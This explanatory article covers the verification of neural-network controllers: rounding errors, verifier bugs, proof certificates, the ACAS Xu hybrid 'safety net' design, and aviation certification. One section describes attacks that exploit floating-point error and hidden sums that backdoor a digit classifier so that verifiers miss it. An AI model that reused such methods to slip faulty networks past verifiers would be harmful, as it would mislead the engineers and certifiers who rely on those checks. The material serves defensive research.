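Computers usually store numbers in *floating-point* format, as a limited number of binary digits multiplied by a power of two, and round any result that doesn't fit. Single precision keeps 24 binary digits, so 2^24 + 1 rounds to 2^24, and 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, calculated from left to right, gives 0. The sum gives 1 if it is reordered as 2^24 − 2^24 + 1 or calculated in double precision. A network's output therefore depends on the number format and on the order in which the chip adds up each neuron's inputs. When many parallel units share the work, as on a graphics processor, that order can change from run to run.

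Small embedded controllers often use *fixed-point* numbers, which are whole numbers with an implied binary point, because fixed-point arithmetic needs simpler circuits. Suppose the robot's chip stores velocities in steps of 1/16 metre per second and rounds down. Two centimetres from the wall, the network's output should be −0.02 metres per second, but the chip rounds it to −0.0625, and half a second later the robot is 1.1 centimetres past the wall.

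Smaller steps reduce the overshoot but don't remove it. If the velocity is too low by e, the next position within 2 metres of the wall is

p + 0.5 · (−p − e) = 0.5 · (p − e)

which is negative whenever p is less than e. At 5 centimetres, an error of −0.1 metres per second takes the robot 2.5 centimetres past the wall. With single-precision numbers, the overshoot would be far too small to measure. But the claim that the robot never passes the wall would still be false, and the induction proof doesn't cover what happens on the other side.

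### Attacks on verified networks

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed how to attack a network through the gap between the proof and the running program. They took images for which a complete verifier, MIPVerify, had proved that small changes could not alter the network's classification, and dimmed each one until the verifier could only just prove it. Then they used the verifier to find the permitted change that came closest to altering the classification, and added tiny random amounts to the pixels until rounding errors altered it. They tried 64 images on five implementations of the same network and succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. An implementation that used a fast calculation method with larger rounding errors accounted for 32 of the successes.

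A 2021 attack by Zombori and colleagues exploited rounding in the optimisation solver that some verifiers use. In *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity tried the attack on a range of verifiers and got results for eight configurations. It succeeded against three of them.

Their own attack works even when the verifier's arithmetic is careful. They hid sums like the one above in a network that recognises handwritten digits, so that an unusual result switched the network to wrong answers. The network was right 98.11% of the time in its normal state and 0.11% of the time when the hidden sum triggered the switch. On a graphics processor, one version failed when it handled images one at a time but worked with batches of ten. All ten verifier configurations missed the version that reacted to the number format and the hardest version that reacted to the order of addition,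 although none of the eight computing environments in the study triggered that last one.

An attacker designed these networks, so engineers who train their own controller have little reason to expect such a sum in it. The results matter more when the network comes from a supplier. They also show that a safety case cannot cite a sound verifier and simply assume that its result covers whatever program the engineers install. Jia and Rinard also warn against proving the property with a small margin and assuming that the margin absorbs the rounding error. The margin helps only if someone has calculated how large that error can be.

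That calculation is realistic for a small controller. Szász and colleagues point out that a verifier can cover the installed program if the program always adds numbers in the same known order and the verifier uses the same order, number format and rounding rule. They also mention fixed-point arithmetic as a promising alternative, because its rounding error has a known limit.

### Treating errors as an opponent

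Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025), in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, build on VerSAILLE, the method that checks a network against a proved control envelope. They treat the errors as a player in a game. The controller picks an action, and an opponent may then change it by any amount up to a limit δ. The opponent can also falsify the sensor reading beforehand. It stands for sensor errors, rounding and imprecise motors alike, and it always does the worst it can, so the proof needs no assumption about how likely an error is. In the title, the controller is the good demon and the opponent is the bad angel. The method has four steps:

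1. Choose the largest error δ that the system should tolerate.
2. Prove that the envelope is *robust*, which means that every state has at least one action that the envelope still allows after the worst error.
3. Prove that the network always chooses such an action.
4. Generate fixed-point code whose rounding error never exceeds δ.

The robot's envelope, −2p ≤ v ≤ 0, fails the second step. At the wall it allows only v = 0, and any error either pushes the robot into the wall or makes it back away, both of which the envelope forbids. No network can pass the third step with this envelope. Without the second step, the engineers might spend weeks retraining the network before they noticed that the envelope was the problem.

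A better envelope lets the robot back away, as long as it stays within 10 metres of the wall:

−2p ≤ v ≤ 2 · (10 − p)

To allow for errors, the network has to stay δ inside both limits, so v must lie between −2p + δ and 2 · (10 − p) − δ. There is always such a velocity if δ is at most 10, so this envelope is robust for δ = 0.1. The original network still fails the third step, because it outputs 0 at the wall, where the velocity now has to be at least 0.1. This one passes:

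v = 0.1 − ReLU(p) + ReLU(p − 2.1)

It makes the robot stop 10 centimetres from the wall and back away if it gets closer. Let e be the velocity error, which lies between −0.1 and 0.1. The proof needs two cases.

- For p from 0 to 2.1, v is 0.1 − p, and the next position is 0.5 · p + 0.05 + 0.5 · e. This is at least 0.5 · p, which is never negative, and at most 0.5 · p + 0.1, which is at most 1.15.
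- For p from 2.1 to 10, v is −2, and the next position is p − 1 + 0.5 · e. This lies between 1.05 and 9.05.

The robot therefore stays between 0 and 10 metres from the wall after every cycle, and the induction works as before. A network verifier can do the same check by treating e as a second input. The crude chip with steps of 1/16 metre per second is now good enough, because its rounding error is always below 0.1.

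The same margin also covers a sensor that reads up to 10 centimetres too far, but not in combination with the largest velocity error. If the sensor reads s metres too far, the next position near the wall is 0.5 · p + 0.05 − 0.5 · s + 0.5 · e. A sensor error of 6 centimetres leaves only 0.04 metres per second for all other errors.

### The cruise-control envelope that failed

Teuber and colleagues tested the method on two cruise controllers and on the vertical collision-avoidance networks. The first cruise controller sets any acceleration within a range, and the 2024 VerSAILLE study had already proved it safe over real numbers. Its envelope was not robust, because it let a car get so close to the one ahead that only braking at exactly the maximum strength could prevent a crash.

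The car in the earlier study's crash was closing at 25 in the model's units. At that speed, with the smallest gap this envelope allows, a car whose brakes deliver 99 instead of 100 is still closing at 2.5 when the gap reaches zero. Teuber and colleagues rewrote the envelope so that it no longer relies on perfect full braking, and proved the new version safe and robust. The network passed the new check without retraining, even with an error of up to 1.0 in the acceleration, so the flaw was only in the envelope.

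The second cruise controller chooses among full braking, constant speed and acceleration by giving each a score. Even the smallest rounding error can change the choice where two scores are nearly equal, so the proof has to show that both choices are safe wherever this can happen. The proof succeeded for errors up to 0.01. For collision avoidance, the researchers tested the two networks that had passed the earlier check, those for "do not climb" and "do not descend", and both passed again.

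| Controller | Verification without errors | Verification with errors | Code generation | Clock cycles per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, any acceleration | 2 min | 9.3 min | 1.5 h | 567 |
| Cruise control, three choices | 59 s | 1 min | 2 h | 579 |
| Collision avoidance, "do not climb" | 19 min | 27 min | 1.7 h | 655 |
| Collision avoidance, "do not descend" | 16 min | 19 min | 1.8 h | 656 |

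Allowing for errors made verification up to 4.6 times slower, but it still took less than half an hour. A tool called Daisy then chose how many bits each number in the program needs. The savings were modest for the first cruise controller, whose code uses 31 and 32 bits instead of 32 throughout and runs no faster. They were larger for a small robot example that uses a simple formula instead of a network. With a tolerance of 0.25 in the velocity, 17 bits were enough instead of 32, and the calculation took 30 clock cycles instead of 68.

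These proofs leave out some errors. The error model for the first cruise controller covers the acceleration but not the sensor readings. Extra programs also unroll the network's loops for Daisy and restore them afterwards, and a chip manufacturer's compiler then compiles the code. A safety case has to give reasons to trust each of these tools.

### Bugs in the verifier

A margin for controller errors doesn't help if the verifier approves a false property. Such mistakes are hard to notice because, when one verifier reports a proof on a difficult problem and no other finds a counterexample, nobody knows the right answer. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) therefore built *SoundnessBench*, a set of problems with known answers. They trained 26 small networks to be wrong at chosen inputs and right nearby, so that the usual search methods would miss the errors. Strong attacks failed to find 206 of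 these counterexamples. In the two networks where the researchers measured the distance, the counterexamples were on average less than a thousandth away from a correctly classified input, much like the robot's half-millimetre band.

Three of the four verifiers tested approved some of the false properties. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both did so on networks with average-pooling layers, which replace small patches of an image by their averages. Both tools calculate bounds with the same library, which incorrectly treated neighbouring patches as never overlapping or leaving gaps. An engineer who used one tool to check the other would have got the same false result from both. The library's developers have fixed the bug. The 2023 version of Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, approved 29 false properties on one tanh network and two transformers. Its developers suspect a problem with an external solver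 but haven't found the cause.

The plain ReLU networks, the kind used for ACAS Xu and the robot, contained 31 of the hidden counterexamples, and no tool approved a false property on these networks. This is only mildly reassuring, because the tools reached no answer for most of those 31 within the 100-second time limit.

In the 2026 verifier competition, Ladner and colleagues counted one wrong answer or missing counterexample for α,β-CROWN, 58 for nnenum, 94 for NeuralSAT and 955 for Agate, which is still in early development. The figures don't show how many were false proofs. The nnenum figure matters here because NCubeV, the tool behind the cruise-control and collision-avoidance proofs, passes its queries to nnenum.

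For borderline properties, the organisers can't say which answer is right. They run every counterexample through one fixed version of a standard program for running neural networks. If the output violates the property by no more than 0.0001, the counterexample earns full points but doesn't count against a tool that proved the property. An engineer can avoid this ambiguity by proving properties with a margin, as the new robot network allows.

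### Certificates and independent checkers

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a verifier's "proved" comes with nothing to inspect. Some verifiers therefore also write a *proof certificate*, a record of the proof that a separate program can check. *Reluplex*-style verifiers split the problem into cases, and the certificate shows why each case contains no counterexample. For the original robot network, whose next position is 0.5 · ReLU(p) + 0.5 · ReLU(p − 2), it could consist of a split at p = 2 and one line for each side:

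- If p is at most 2, a counterexample needs 0.5 · p < 0, which contradicts p ≥ 0.
- If p is at least 2, a counterexample needs p − 1 < 0, which contradicts p ≥ 2.

The checker only has to confirm that the two cases cover the whole range and that each contradiction is real, regardless of how the verifier found the split. It can therefore be far simpler than the verifier. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) makes this the main argument for certificates, since verifiers are usually too complex to prove correct.

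The proof checker also has to be trustworthy. Marabou's built-in checker is written in C++ and uses floating-point arithmetic, so it could make rounding errors too. According to *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025), such doubts led to the first certified proof checker for network verification.

Certificates also take time and storage, because verifiers record many intermediate results that the final proof doesn't need. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025), removing them made proofs 37 to 82% smaller on average and checking 30 to 88% faster. Some verifiers first replace the network with a simpler one, and *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that existing tools can't produce certificates for this method. It proposes a two-part certificate, with one part for the simpler network and another showing that the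 simpler network covers everything the original can do. The competition doesn't require certificates yet, but its organisers name requiring them as a long-term goal.

Another approach puts the checker inside a *proof assistant*, a program in which people write proofs and a small, well-tested core checks every step. *TorchLean* (2026) does this in Lean. It treats outside verifiers as untrusted and checks the bounds they supply. The Lean version of α,β-CROWN's full method is still unfinished, so the tightest bounds have to come from outside tools in a form that TorchLean can check.

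### Joining the two proofs

The safety of the closed loop depends on connecting a proof about the network to a proof about the plant. In the 2024 VerSAILLE study, the researchers did this by hand. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026) automate it in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*. Engineers write the network's property once, in a language called Vehicle. Vehicle passes the property to the network verifier Marabou and exports it to one of four proof assistants, where the engineers prove that any network with this property keeps the system safe.

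The main example is a device that decides how much of a drug to give a patient. Marabou checked that the drug already in the body plus the peak from the next dose never exceeds the safe limit. A proof of about 1,200 lines in the proof assistant Rocq uses this result to show that no number of doses leads to an overdose, provided that the drug follows the equations for absorption and elimination.

Rocq doesn't check Marabou's result, however. The exported file states the network's property as an axiom, which Rocq accepts without proof. Daggitt and colleagues say that the proof assistant has to trust Vehicle and the network verifier, and they hope to add certificates later.

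Their appendix shows why the translation needs checking too. It includes the files that Vehicle exports for a second example, a car in a crosswind. The file for the proof assistant Agda rescales a sensor reading x as (x + 4)/8. The Rocq file omits the brackets, so under the usual rules it calculates x + 4/8. This may be a misprint, but as printed, at most one of the files can match the property that Marabou checked.

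### The software around the network

The code that calls the network can also go wrong. It might give the network the reading from the previous cycle, swap two inputs, or load the wrong one of the 45 ACAS Xu networks. The proof about the right network would still be correct, but it would not apply to the decision the system made.

Attala, Yan and colleagues (2025) at the University of York address this question in *Process-Algebraic Semantics for Verifying Intelligent Robotic Control Software*. They use RoboChart, a graphical language in which engineers design robot software as state machines that exchange messages. They added a new kind of component for neural networks, which contains the weights, the order of the inputs and outputs, and the ranges for rescaling them. The design tool rejects a model if, for example, the number of ranges doesn't match the number of inputs.

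The tool then translates the design into Circus, a mathematical language for programs that run side by side and communicate. Each neuron becomes a small process that waits for values from the previous layer, calculates its result and sends it on. This puts the network in the same form as the state machines around it, so one proof can cover both.

The York example is the control software of a Segway, a self-balancing two-wheeled vehicle. A network called AnglePIDANN replaces a conventional controller for the vehicle's angle, and the researchers want to prove that the new component conforms to the old one. They used the proof assistant Isabelle to prove a theorem that reduces this claim to conditions on the network's outputs, which Marabou can check. This is again a comparison with a trusted expert, but it also covers the messages that the component exchanges with the rest of the software.

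Some steps in this chain are still manual, and the formal model covers only ReLU networks so far. The model also uses real numbers, so the final code and its rounding need separate evidence.

For a controller as small as the robot's, engineers can get much of that evidence by testing every possible input. If the distance sensor reports whole millimetres from 0 to 10 metres, there are only 10,001 readings. The engineers can run the installed program on each one, on the real chip, and confirm that the velocity is within 0.1 metres per second of the verified network's. This would reveal a wrong weight, a compiler bug or a rescaling mistake. Testing every input becomes impractical for controllers with more inputs, since even 100 values for each of the five ACAS Xu inputs would make 10 billion combinations.

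## What does a full case look like for one real controller?

The tools described so far each support one or two claims of a safety case. In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, Mathieu Damour, Claire Pagetti and colleagues took a single learned controller from training to an argument for certifiers. The controller is for ACAS Xu, a drone collision-avoidance system whose score tables are too large for aircraft computers. Their design replaces the tables with neural networks only where a verifier has proved that the two give similar advice, and keeps the original tables everywhere else.

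### A network with a piece of the table behind it

Damour and colleagues call the stored pieces of table the *safety net*. In each one-second cycle, a *check module* looks up whether the current situation lies in a region where the networks failed verification. If it does, the safety net supplies the advisory; otherwise, a network does.

The check module looks only at the inputs, unlike the decision monitors described earlier, which check the network's answer. Engineers identified the bad input regions before the first flight. The fallback is the expert that the network copied.

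The robot could use the same design. Suppose its engineers have a table of the human driver's velocities at every half metre: 0 at the wall, −0.5 at half a metre, −1 at 1 metre, and so on to −2. The table divides the 10 metres into 20 strips. In each strip, a verifier checks that the network's velocity lies between the table's values at the two ends. The faulty network that sets −3 in a narrow band just above 1.4 metres fails in the strip from 1 to 1.5 metres, where the table's values are −1 and −1.5. The robot then uses the table in that strip and the network in the other 19.

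Engineers normally hold back part of the data to check that a network hasn't *overfitted*, meaning that it has memorised its training examples and does badly on new ones. Here, though, the table is the complete specification, so the engineers want the network to memorise it. Damour and colleagues therefore trained and evaluated on the whole table and encouraged overfitting. Even if a network matches the table at every grid point, its output could still vary wildly between them, so the verifier has to cover the space between the points as well.

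The table is hard to copy in some places, such as where the scores jump from 0 to 15,000 as the intruder comes within about 5,000 feet. Damour and colleagues found that networks that learn the scores did better than networks that learn only the chosen advisory. They also compared layers of equal width with layers that get narrower towards the output, and kept one design of each kind. The first has six hidden layers of 50 neurons, and the second has hidden layers of 128, 64, 32 and 16.

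Overall accuracy overstates how well such networks perform. Beyond 10,000 feet, 95% of the table's advisories are "clear of conflict", which is easy to learn. Below 5,000 feet, only 15% are, and most of the rest are strong turns. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) compared the tables with five of the older networks that Katz and colleagues had verified. The networks matched the table in 92 to 99% of the states where its advisory is "clear of conflict", but in only 57 to 70% of the states where it is a turn. Part of the gap may arise because the tables have nearly 90 million states for each previous advisory and the networks learned from a much smaller set.

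### Checking 304,000 boxes

The verification uses the box rule described earlier, which allows a network to give, within a box between neighbouring grid points, only advisories that the table gives at some corner of that box. To keep the number of boxes manageable, Damour and colleagues fixed the drone's speed at 438 feet per second and the intruder's at 414, and considered only aircraft that have already lost vertical separation. The remaining variables, distance, direction and heading, make 304,000 three-dimensional boxes.

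They first ran DeepPoly, a fast verifier based on linear bounds, on all the boxes. Two exact solvers, Reluplex and Planet, then checked the boxes it could not settle. For the three sets of networks they checked, DeepPoly took 14 to 16 minutes and the exact solvers took 48 to 63 hours. DeepPoly settled the regions where one advisory scores much better than the others. The exact solvers were needed for the regions where ACAS Xu orders a turn, which matter most.

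The boxes that failed go into the safety net. Each takes 24 bytes because it has a lower and an upper limit in each of three dimensions, stored as four-byte numbers. For the older networks, the failed boxes took up 974 kilobytes, which is about 40,600 boxes or 13% of the total. For the two new designs, the paper gives 4.1 and 4.0 kilobytes, or roughly 170 boxes each.

These last figures are doubtful. Christensen and colleagues quote 162 and 39 kilobytes for what seem to be the same two designs, or about 6,750 and 1,600 boxes at 24 bytes each. Even 6,750 is only 2% of the boxes, so the design would still work. But the safety argument depends on every failed box being in the safety net, so a reviewer would want a record of how many failed. The 24 bytes cover only the box's limits. Storing the table's scores at the eight corners, five two-byte numbers each, would add another 80 bytes per box.

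The published memory figures for the networks also disagree. The 2021 paper puts the older set at 150 megabytes, but the 45 networks in that set have 13,305 weights and constants each and need only about 2.4 megabytes. The full tables take 4 gigabytes, so with one pair of speeds the whole hybrid controller needs around a thousandth of their memory.

### What "similar advice" allows

The property Damour and colleagues proved is weaker than their stated guarantee that the network's outputs are identical to the table's. In 87% of the boxes, the table gives the same advisory at every corner, so a network that passes must give that advisory throughout the box. In the other 13%, it may give any of the corner advisories anywhere in the box. For example, if the table gives "strong left" at one corner and "strong right" at another, a network that gives "strong left" next to the "strong right" corner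 still passes.

In the strip next to the wall, the table gives the robot a velocity of 0 at the wall and −0.5 at half a metre. A network could output −0.5 throughout the strip and still pass, because it matches the table at one end. At 10 centimetres from the wall, that velocity would take the robot 15 centimetres past it.

The table's own advice between grid points is also unclear. Boniol and colleagues describe a lookup that uses the nearest grid point, while Christensen and colleagues describe one that interpolates the scores, and the two can give different advice. Suppose three advisories score 0, 10 and 4 at one grid point and 10, 0 and 4 at the next, and the lowest score wins. Halfway between them, the interpolated scores are 5, 5 and 4, so the third advisory wins even though it wins at neither grid point. Anyone basing a safety case on agreement with the table has to specify which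 lookup they mean.

### The argument for certifiers

The assurance case has 120 elements and covers the development of the whole system under ARP4754A, the guidance for developing aircraft systems. Its notation resembles the Goal Structuring Notation but adds defeaters and, for each step of reasoning, a *backing*, which is a reason to trust that kind of step. Damour and colleagues printed three parts of the case.

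The first part of the case covers the requirements. The tables are the reference, so each component must match them wherever it is in control, and the check module must switch at the right places. The case also includes a parallel claim about performance, which the paper doesn't develop.

The second part, on robustness, takes its claim from an earlier argument pattern that requires developers to identify and mitigate real situations the learned component can't handle. The box-by-box verification identifies these situations, and the safety net mitigates them. This is the strongest part because the project can continue after a failed proof, with a larger safety net.

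The third part is validation, meaning evidence that the finished system does what its users need. Damour and colleagues do not rely on a proof that the networks match the standardised tables alone, even though authorities have already recognised those tables. Because nobody can trace a network's decision back to a requirement, they record as a defeater that the use of standardised data may not be sufficient to show conformity. They respond with simulations that compare the hybrid controller with the real tables in many encounter geometries.

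That answer addresses only half of the defeater. The simulations could reveal a wrong switch or a bad sequence of decisions within the boxes where the network has some freedom, but not a mistake in the tables, because a hybrid controller that repeats the mistake matches the tables perfectly.

### Which claims the case supports

The table compares the published parts with the eight claims that the whole argument has to establish.

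| Claim | What the hybrid case offers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The formal property is the right one. | The tables are part of the standard. | Whether the tables' advice is safe |
| The network has the property everywhere. | Proofs in the boxes that passed, stored table in the others | Other speeds, and aircraft that are still vertically separated |
| The property makes the closed loop safe. | Simulated comparison with the tables | A closed-loop proof |
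| The plant model covers the real plant. | The encounter model behind the tables | Whether real encounters fit that model |
| The running program behaves like the verified network. | Existing standards for ordinary software and hardware | Rounding errors where two scores are close |
| The verification tool is trustworthy. | Known verifiers | A second check of each box, or a proof certificate |
| The system stays in its operating region. | Fixed input ranges, taken from the tables | Encounters outside those ranges |
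| Changes reopen the case. | A procedure that can rebuild the safety net | Two to three days of computing for each new set of networks |

Damour and colleagues planned to use reachability analysis to add the closed-loop evidence. The partial proof by Clavière and colleagues covers only the networks, also at one pair of speeds.

The fixed speeds are the largest gap in the second claim. Damour and colleagues justify them as usually the worst case, because the decisions are similar when an aircraft flies more slowly. Bak and Tran give a reason to doubt this for the closed loop. At speeds of 200 and 185 feet per second, they could prove in about a minute that a version of the older networks with rounded inputs avoids collisions, but they found collisions when they allowed the whole range of speeds. In their random simulations of aircraft at the same height, the typical collision had a drone flying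 at about 130 feet per second and an intruder at about 1,000, far from both pairs of fixed speeds. In another encounter, the drone was already moving out of the path of an intruder behind it, and the network turned the drone back into that path.

In a second run, the Toulouse group let both speeds vary, according to *CertifAI* (2023), a set of slides from ANITI, the city's artificial intelligence institute. The table has 12 values for each speed, and so 11 intervals, which multiplies the 304,000 boxes by 121, to 36.8 million. One set of networks passed in 93.4% of the boxes after 29 days of computing. Another set, probably trained so that small input changes can't change the output much, passed in 92.9% after three days. Reluplex's original networks would have taken more than a year.

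Covering more speeds also makes the safety net larger. About 2.4 million boxes failed in the 29-day run. Each five-dimensional box takes 40 bytes, so the limits of the failed boxes alone need 97 megabytes, about 40 times as much as the networks. That is still a small fraction of 4 gigabytes, but memory use now depends mostly on how many boxes the verifier can prove. The run also covers only one of the nine values that the networks use for the time until vertical separation is lost.

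Numerical error is the other gap, because the box proofs assume exact arithmetic and the network's best two scores can nearly tie. ANITI has since built a generator that turns the trained network into C code, and the code's outputs differ from the training software's by about a millionth. This difference was measured on test inputs, so it doesn't bound the error. A verifier could account for the error by requiring the permitted advisory to win by more than twice a proven error limit, and any box that failed this stricter check would go into the safety net.

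The generator also helps with timing. For the design with narrowing layers, an analysis tool put the longest possible run at 6.1 million processor cycles. A slow 60-megahertz processor would take about a tenth of a second to run them, and the system allows one second.

### Are the tables safe?

The whole case depends on the premise that a controller is safe if it agrees with the tables. The most thorough test of that premise concerns a sister system, ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, which tells pilots to climb or descend. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, examined its score table with the team that designed it, as part of the system's development.

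They first worked out a *safe region* for each advisory, the set of intruder positions and speeds for which a pilot who follows the advisory will avoid a near mid-air collision. They proved the regions correct in KeYmaera, the predecessor of KeYmaera X. Checking one entry of the table takes only simple arithmetic, so they could check all 648,591,384,375 grid points. They counted a grid point as a counterexample if it was outside the safe region for the table's advisory but inside the safe region for another advisory.

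About 15 billion points, or 2.3%, were counterexamples when the pilot reacted after three seconds, compared with 2.4% when the pilot reacted immediately. The other 97.7% in the three-second case includes points where no advisory could have prevented a near-collision, so not every one of them is safe.

In one counterexample, the airliner is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute. An intruder 4,000 feet away and 1,200 feet higher is descending at the same rate, and the horizontal gap is closing at 180 feet per second. If both aircraft continue as they are, they pass through the same height after 12 seconds, while they are still far apart horizontally. When the horizontal gap closes about 10 seconds later, the airliner is roughly 1,000 feet above the intruder. But the table's advice is "do not climb". The airliner levels off, the intruder keeps descending towards it, and the two come within 67 feet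 of each other vertically. The designers traced this mainly to poor estimates of horizontal timing in the table and began to improve them.

A hybrid controller built from that table would give the same advice. It could even undo a lucky mistake by the network. A network that kept the airliner climbing would have disagreed with the table, so the verifier would have sent that box to the safety net.

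The 2.3% figure overstates the danger, as Jeannin and colleagues explain. Their model assumes that pilots follow the first advisory forever, while the real system can strengthen or reverse it a second later. It also assumes that both aircraft fly straight, apart from the airliner's own climb or descent, and it ignores the system's in-flight adjustments, such as those for nearby ground. The table's designers were also minimising the probability of a near-collision while avoiding needless alarms, which allows some bad outcomes in rare cases. The study does not directly cover the ACAS Xu tables, which contain turns.

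The evidence for those is weaker. Boniol and colleagues checked the ten older rules that Katz and colleagues had written for the networks against the ACAS Xu tables. Four of the ten failed for at least two of the five tables. One of the four is the rule that "clear of conflict" is never the worst option for a distant, slow intruder, which Katz and colleagues had already judged to be a bad rule. Boniol and colleagues' method keeps only the winning advisory, so it isn't clear how they tested a rule about the worst one. These failures may be due more to the rules than to the tables. Boniol and colleagues ask whether the final authority should be the table or a statement of what pilots and engineers expect.

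Damour and colleagues' reply that authorities have recognised the tables has some merit. The drone tables went through a formal standards process. Minutes from the US standards body RTCA (2021) show that its committee had agreed how to deal with every comment on the draft and was preparing to send it for publication. A 2025 European Union regulation opened European airspace to aircraft that carry the airliner version.

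The hybrid case therefore supports only the claim that replacing the tables with this controller adds little risk. That is useful to an operator who could legally fly the tables if they fit in memory. It doesn't make the tables any safer, and recognition by an authority is a reason to trust them, not a proof. A stronger case could combine the two methods. Engineers could calculate safe regions for turns, as Jeannin and colleagues did for climbs and descents, and mark every box where the table's advice lies outside its safe region and a safer advisory exists. The safety net would then store the safer advisory for those boxes. Jeannin and colleagues suggested a similar correction for the airliner system, made either when calculating the table or in flight.

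### What changed after 2021

The argument changed first. In *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques*, Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues (2022) rebuilt it from reusable patterns that follow a draft aviation standard for machine learning. They warn that parts of the argument may have to change, because the standard's working group had not yet published anything. Gabreau had also worked on the original design.

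Other follow-up work concerns the program that runs on the aircraft. *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (2023) extends a file format for neural networks so that engineers can trace how a trained model is divided among parallel processors. This better supports the case's claim about that program, although the order in which it adds numbers still needs separate evidence.

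In 2026, Christensen and colleagues, a German team, published the first safety nets that others can download and rerun. They used simplified open-source versions of the two collision-avoidance systems and replaced the proofs with plain testing, which needs no verifier. They ran the networks at every grid point and stored each point where the advisory was wrong. In flight, the software rounds the situation to the nearest grid point before running the networks, so no untested input ever reaches them. This removes the uncertainty about what happens inside a box.

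But rounding changes the controller. The simplified turning system has only 32 distances between 0 and 56,000 feet, and it gives the same advice for all situations that round to the same point. An original table that interpolates would respond more smoothly.

The sizes vary widely between the two systems:

| System | Networks | Stored table entries | Share of points the networks get right |
|---|---|---|---|
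| Turns, 40 networks | 3.2 MiB | 1.5 MiB | 99.65% |
| Climbs and descents, 9 networks | 1.4 MiB | 221.4 MiB | 97.77% |

The second system's networks are wrong at only about 2% of the points, but there are 36 million points, and each stored entry takes about 280 bytes. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format would reduce the total storage to about 20 mebibytes. Neither result shows how large a real system would be. Their turning system fixes both speeds at 200 feet per second, and the full standard would have roughly 20,000 times as many states for each network.

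Boniol and colleagues question whether the networks are needed. They convert the tables into *binary decision diagrams*, which reach an advisory through a series of yes-or-no questions about the binary digits of the inputs. Large regions of each table share the same advice, so the diagram can merge identical branches. Each 944-megabyte table shrinks to between 1.8 and 2.8 megabytes, and all five together take about 12 megabytes. Boniol and colleagues ran the generated code on every table entry and confirmed that it reproduces the advisories exactly. On a small embedded board, a decision took 7 microseconds on average, compared with 514 for a network.

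If the requirement is agreement with the table, the diagrams are a simpler way to meet it, with no training, safety net or network verifier to defend. Their one clear disadvantage is that they store only the winning advisory, and ACAS Xu needs the scores of all five to avoid several intruders at once. The hybrid controller's networks do produce scores, but the proofs cover only which advisory wins, so its safety case doesn't cover encounters with several intruders either.

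## Would a regulator or certifier accept such a case?

A regulator would probably accept a safety case for a trained network in an advisory function whose failure would have minor effects, though so far such acceptance has been based on tests rather than proofs. Neither the European nor the US aviation regulator has settled what evidence would be enough for a controller whose failure could destroy an aircraft. There seems to be no public report of a civil aviation regulator approving a learned controller on the basis of formal verification.

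### Why ordinary software rules fit a network badly

Aircraft software normally has to meet DO-178C, a standard that both regulators accept. It sorts software into five assurance levels by the worst effect a failure could have, from A (catastrophic) to E (no effect on safety). Level C covers major effects and level D minor ones. A level A program has to meet 71 objectives and a level D program 26.

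Many of the objectives concern *traceability*. Engineers break each requirement down until it is detailed enough to write code from, so that a reviewer can find which requirement a piece of code serves. Nobody can say which requirement one of the 13,000 weights in an ACAS Xu network serves. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer), a comparison of the European and US approaches by engineers from three aerospace companies, lists this among the main obstacles.

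*Structural coverage* is also a problem. Engineers measure which parts of the code their tests have run, because untested code may contain a function that nobody asked for. For a network, one test can reach 100% coverage. When the robot reads a distance of 1 metre, the network's first neuron is active and its second is inactive, so this one test runs every line of the program and both branches of the ReLU. The same test would almost certainly reach 100% on the larger network too, without detecting the faulty band just above 1.4 metres. Cofer (2023) adds that coverage can't reveal missing requirements or insufficient training data.

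Level D requires neither structural coverage nor a check of the most detailed requirements, so it is the easiest level for a neural network to meet.

### What credit a proof can earn

DO-333, a supplement published with DO-178C in 2011, allows but does not require engineers to replace some reviews and tests with formal proofs. The method must be sound, and engineers must justify its assumptions. Some tests on the real hardware are still required. Where proofs replace tests, engineers also need a substitute for structural coverage, which means showing that the requirements are complete and that the program contains no unintended function.

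That last condition is hard to meet for a network. The robot's rule v ≥ −2p allows a robot that never moves, so it is not a complete set of requirements. The ten rules for the ACAS Xu networks are not complete either. A table that fixes the right advisory in every situation comes much closer to being complete, which favours the hybrid controller from the previous section.

The certifier also has to trust the verifier. Under DO-178C, a tool that replaces or automates a task needs *qualification*, a documented demonstration that it works as intended, if nobody checks its output. A companion standard, DO-330, defines five qualification levels, the strictest of which apply to tools that could put an error into the installed program, such as the code generators described earlier. A network verifier can only miss an error, so one of the two lightest levels applies. The lightest level mainly requires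 engineers to write down what the tool must do and test that it does it. The hidden counterexamples of SoundnessBench would make good tests. However, research verifiers change every year, and engineers would have to assess each new version.

Proof certificates could reduce this work. If a small independent program checks every proof, engineers can qualify the checker instead of the verifier. In a paper for Asia-Pacific authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) similarly says that AI-based tools may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their output.

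A proof about the final weights also makes the training software less important. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA expects developers to qualify the training environment only if they claim credit for it.

### What aviation regulators ask for

EASA's main guidance, a concept paper whose second issue dates from March 2024, calls for *learning assurance*, meaning evidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. Developers have to check the quality of their data, test the network on independent data, and show that converting it for the aircraft's hardware doesn't degrade it. They also have to calculate a *generalisation bound*, a limit on how much worse the network may do on inputs it hasn't seen.

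Parts of this are awkward for a network that copies a table, because its developers train on every entry and have no independent data left. Generalisation bounds are a problem for everyone. Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues warn in *MLEAP*, the report of a research project for EASA, that some measures used for such bounds correlate negatively with how well networks generalise. They also found no single method that was sufficient for judging the completeness of training data.

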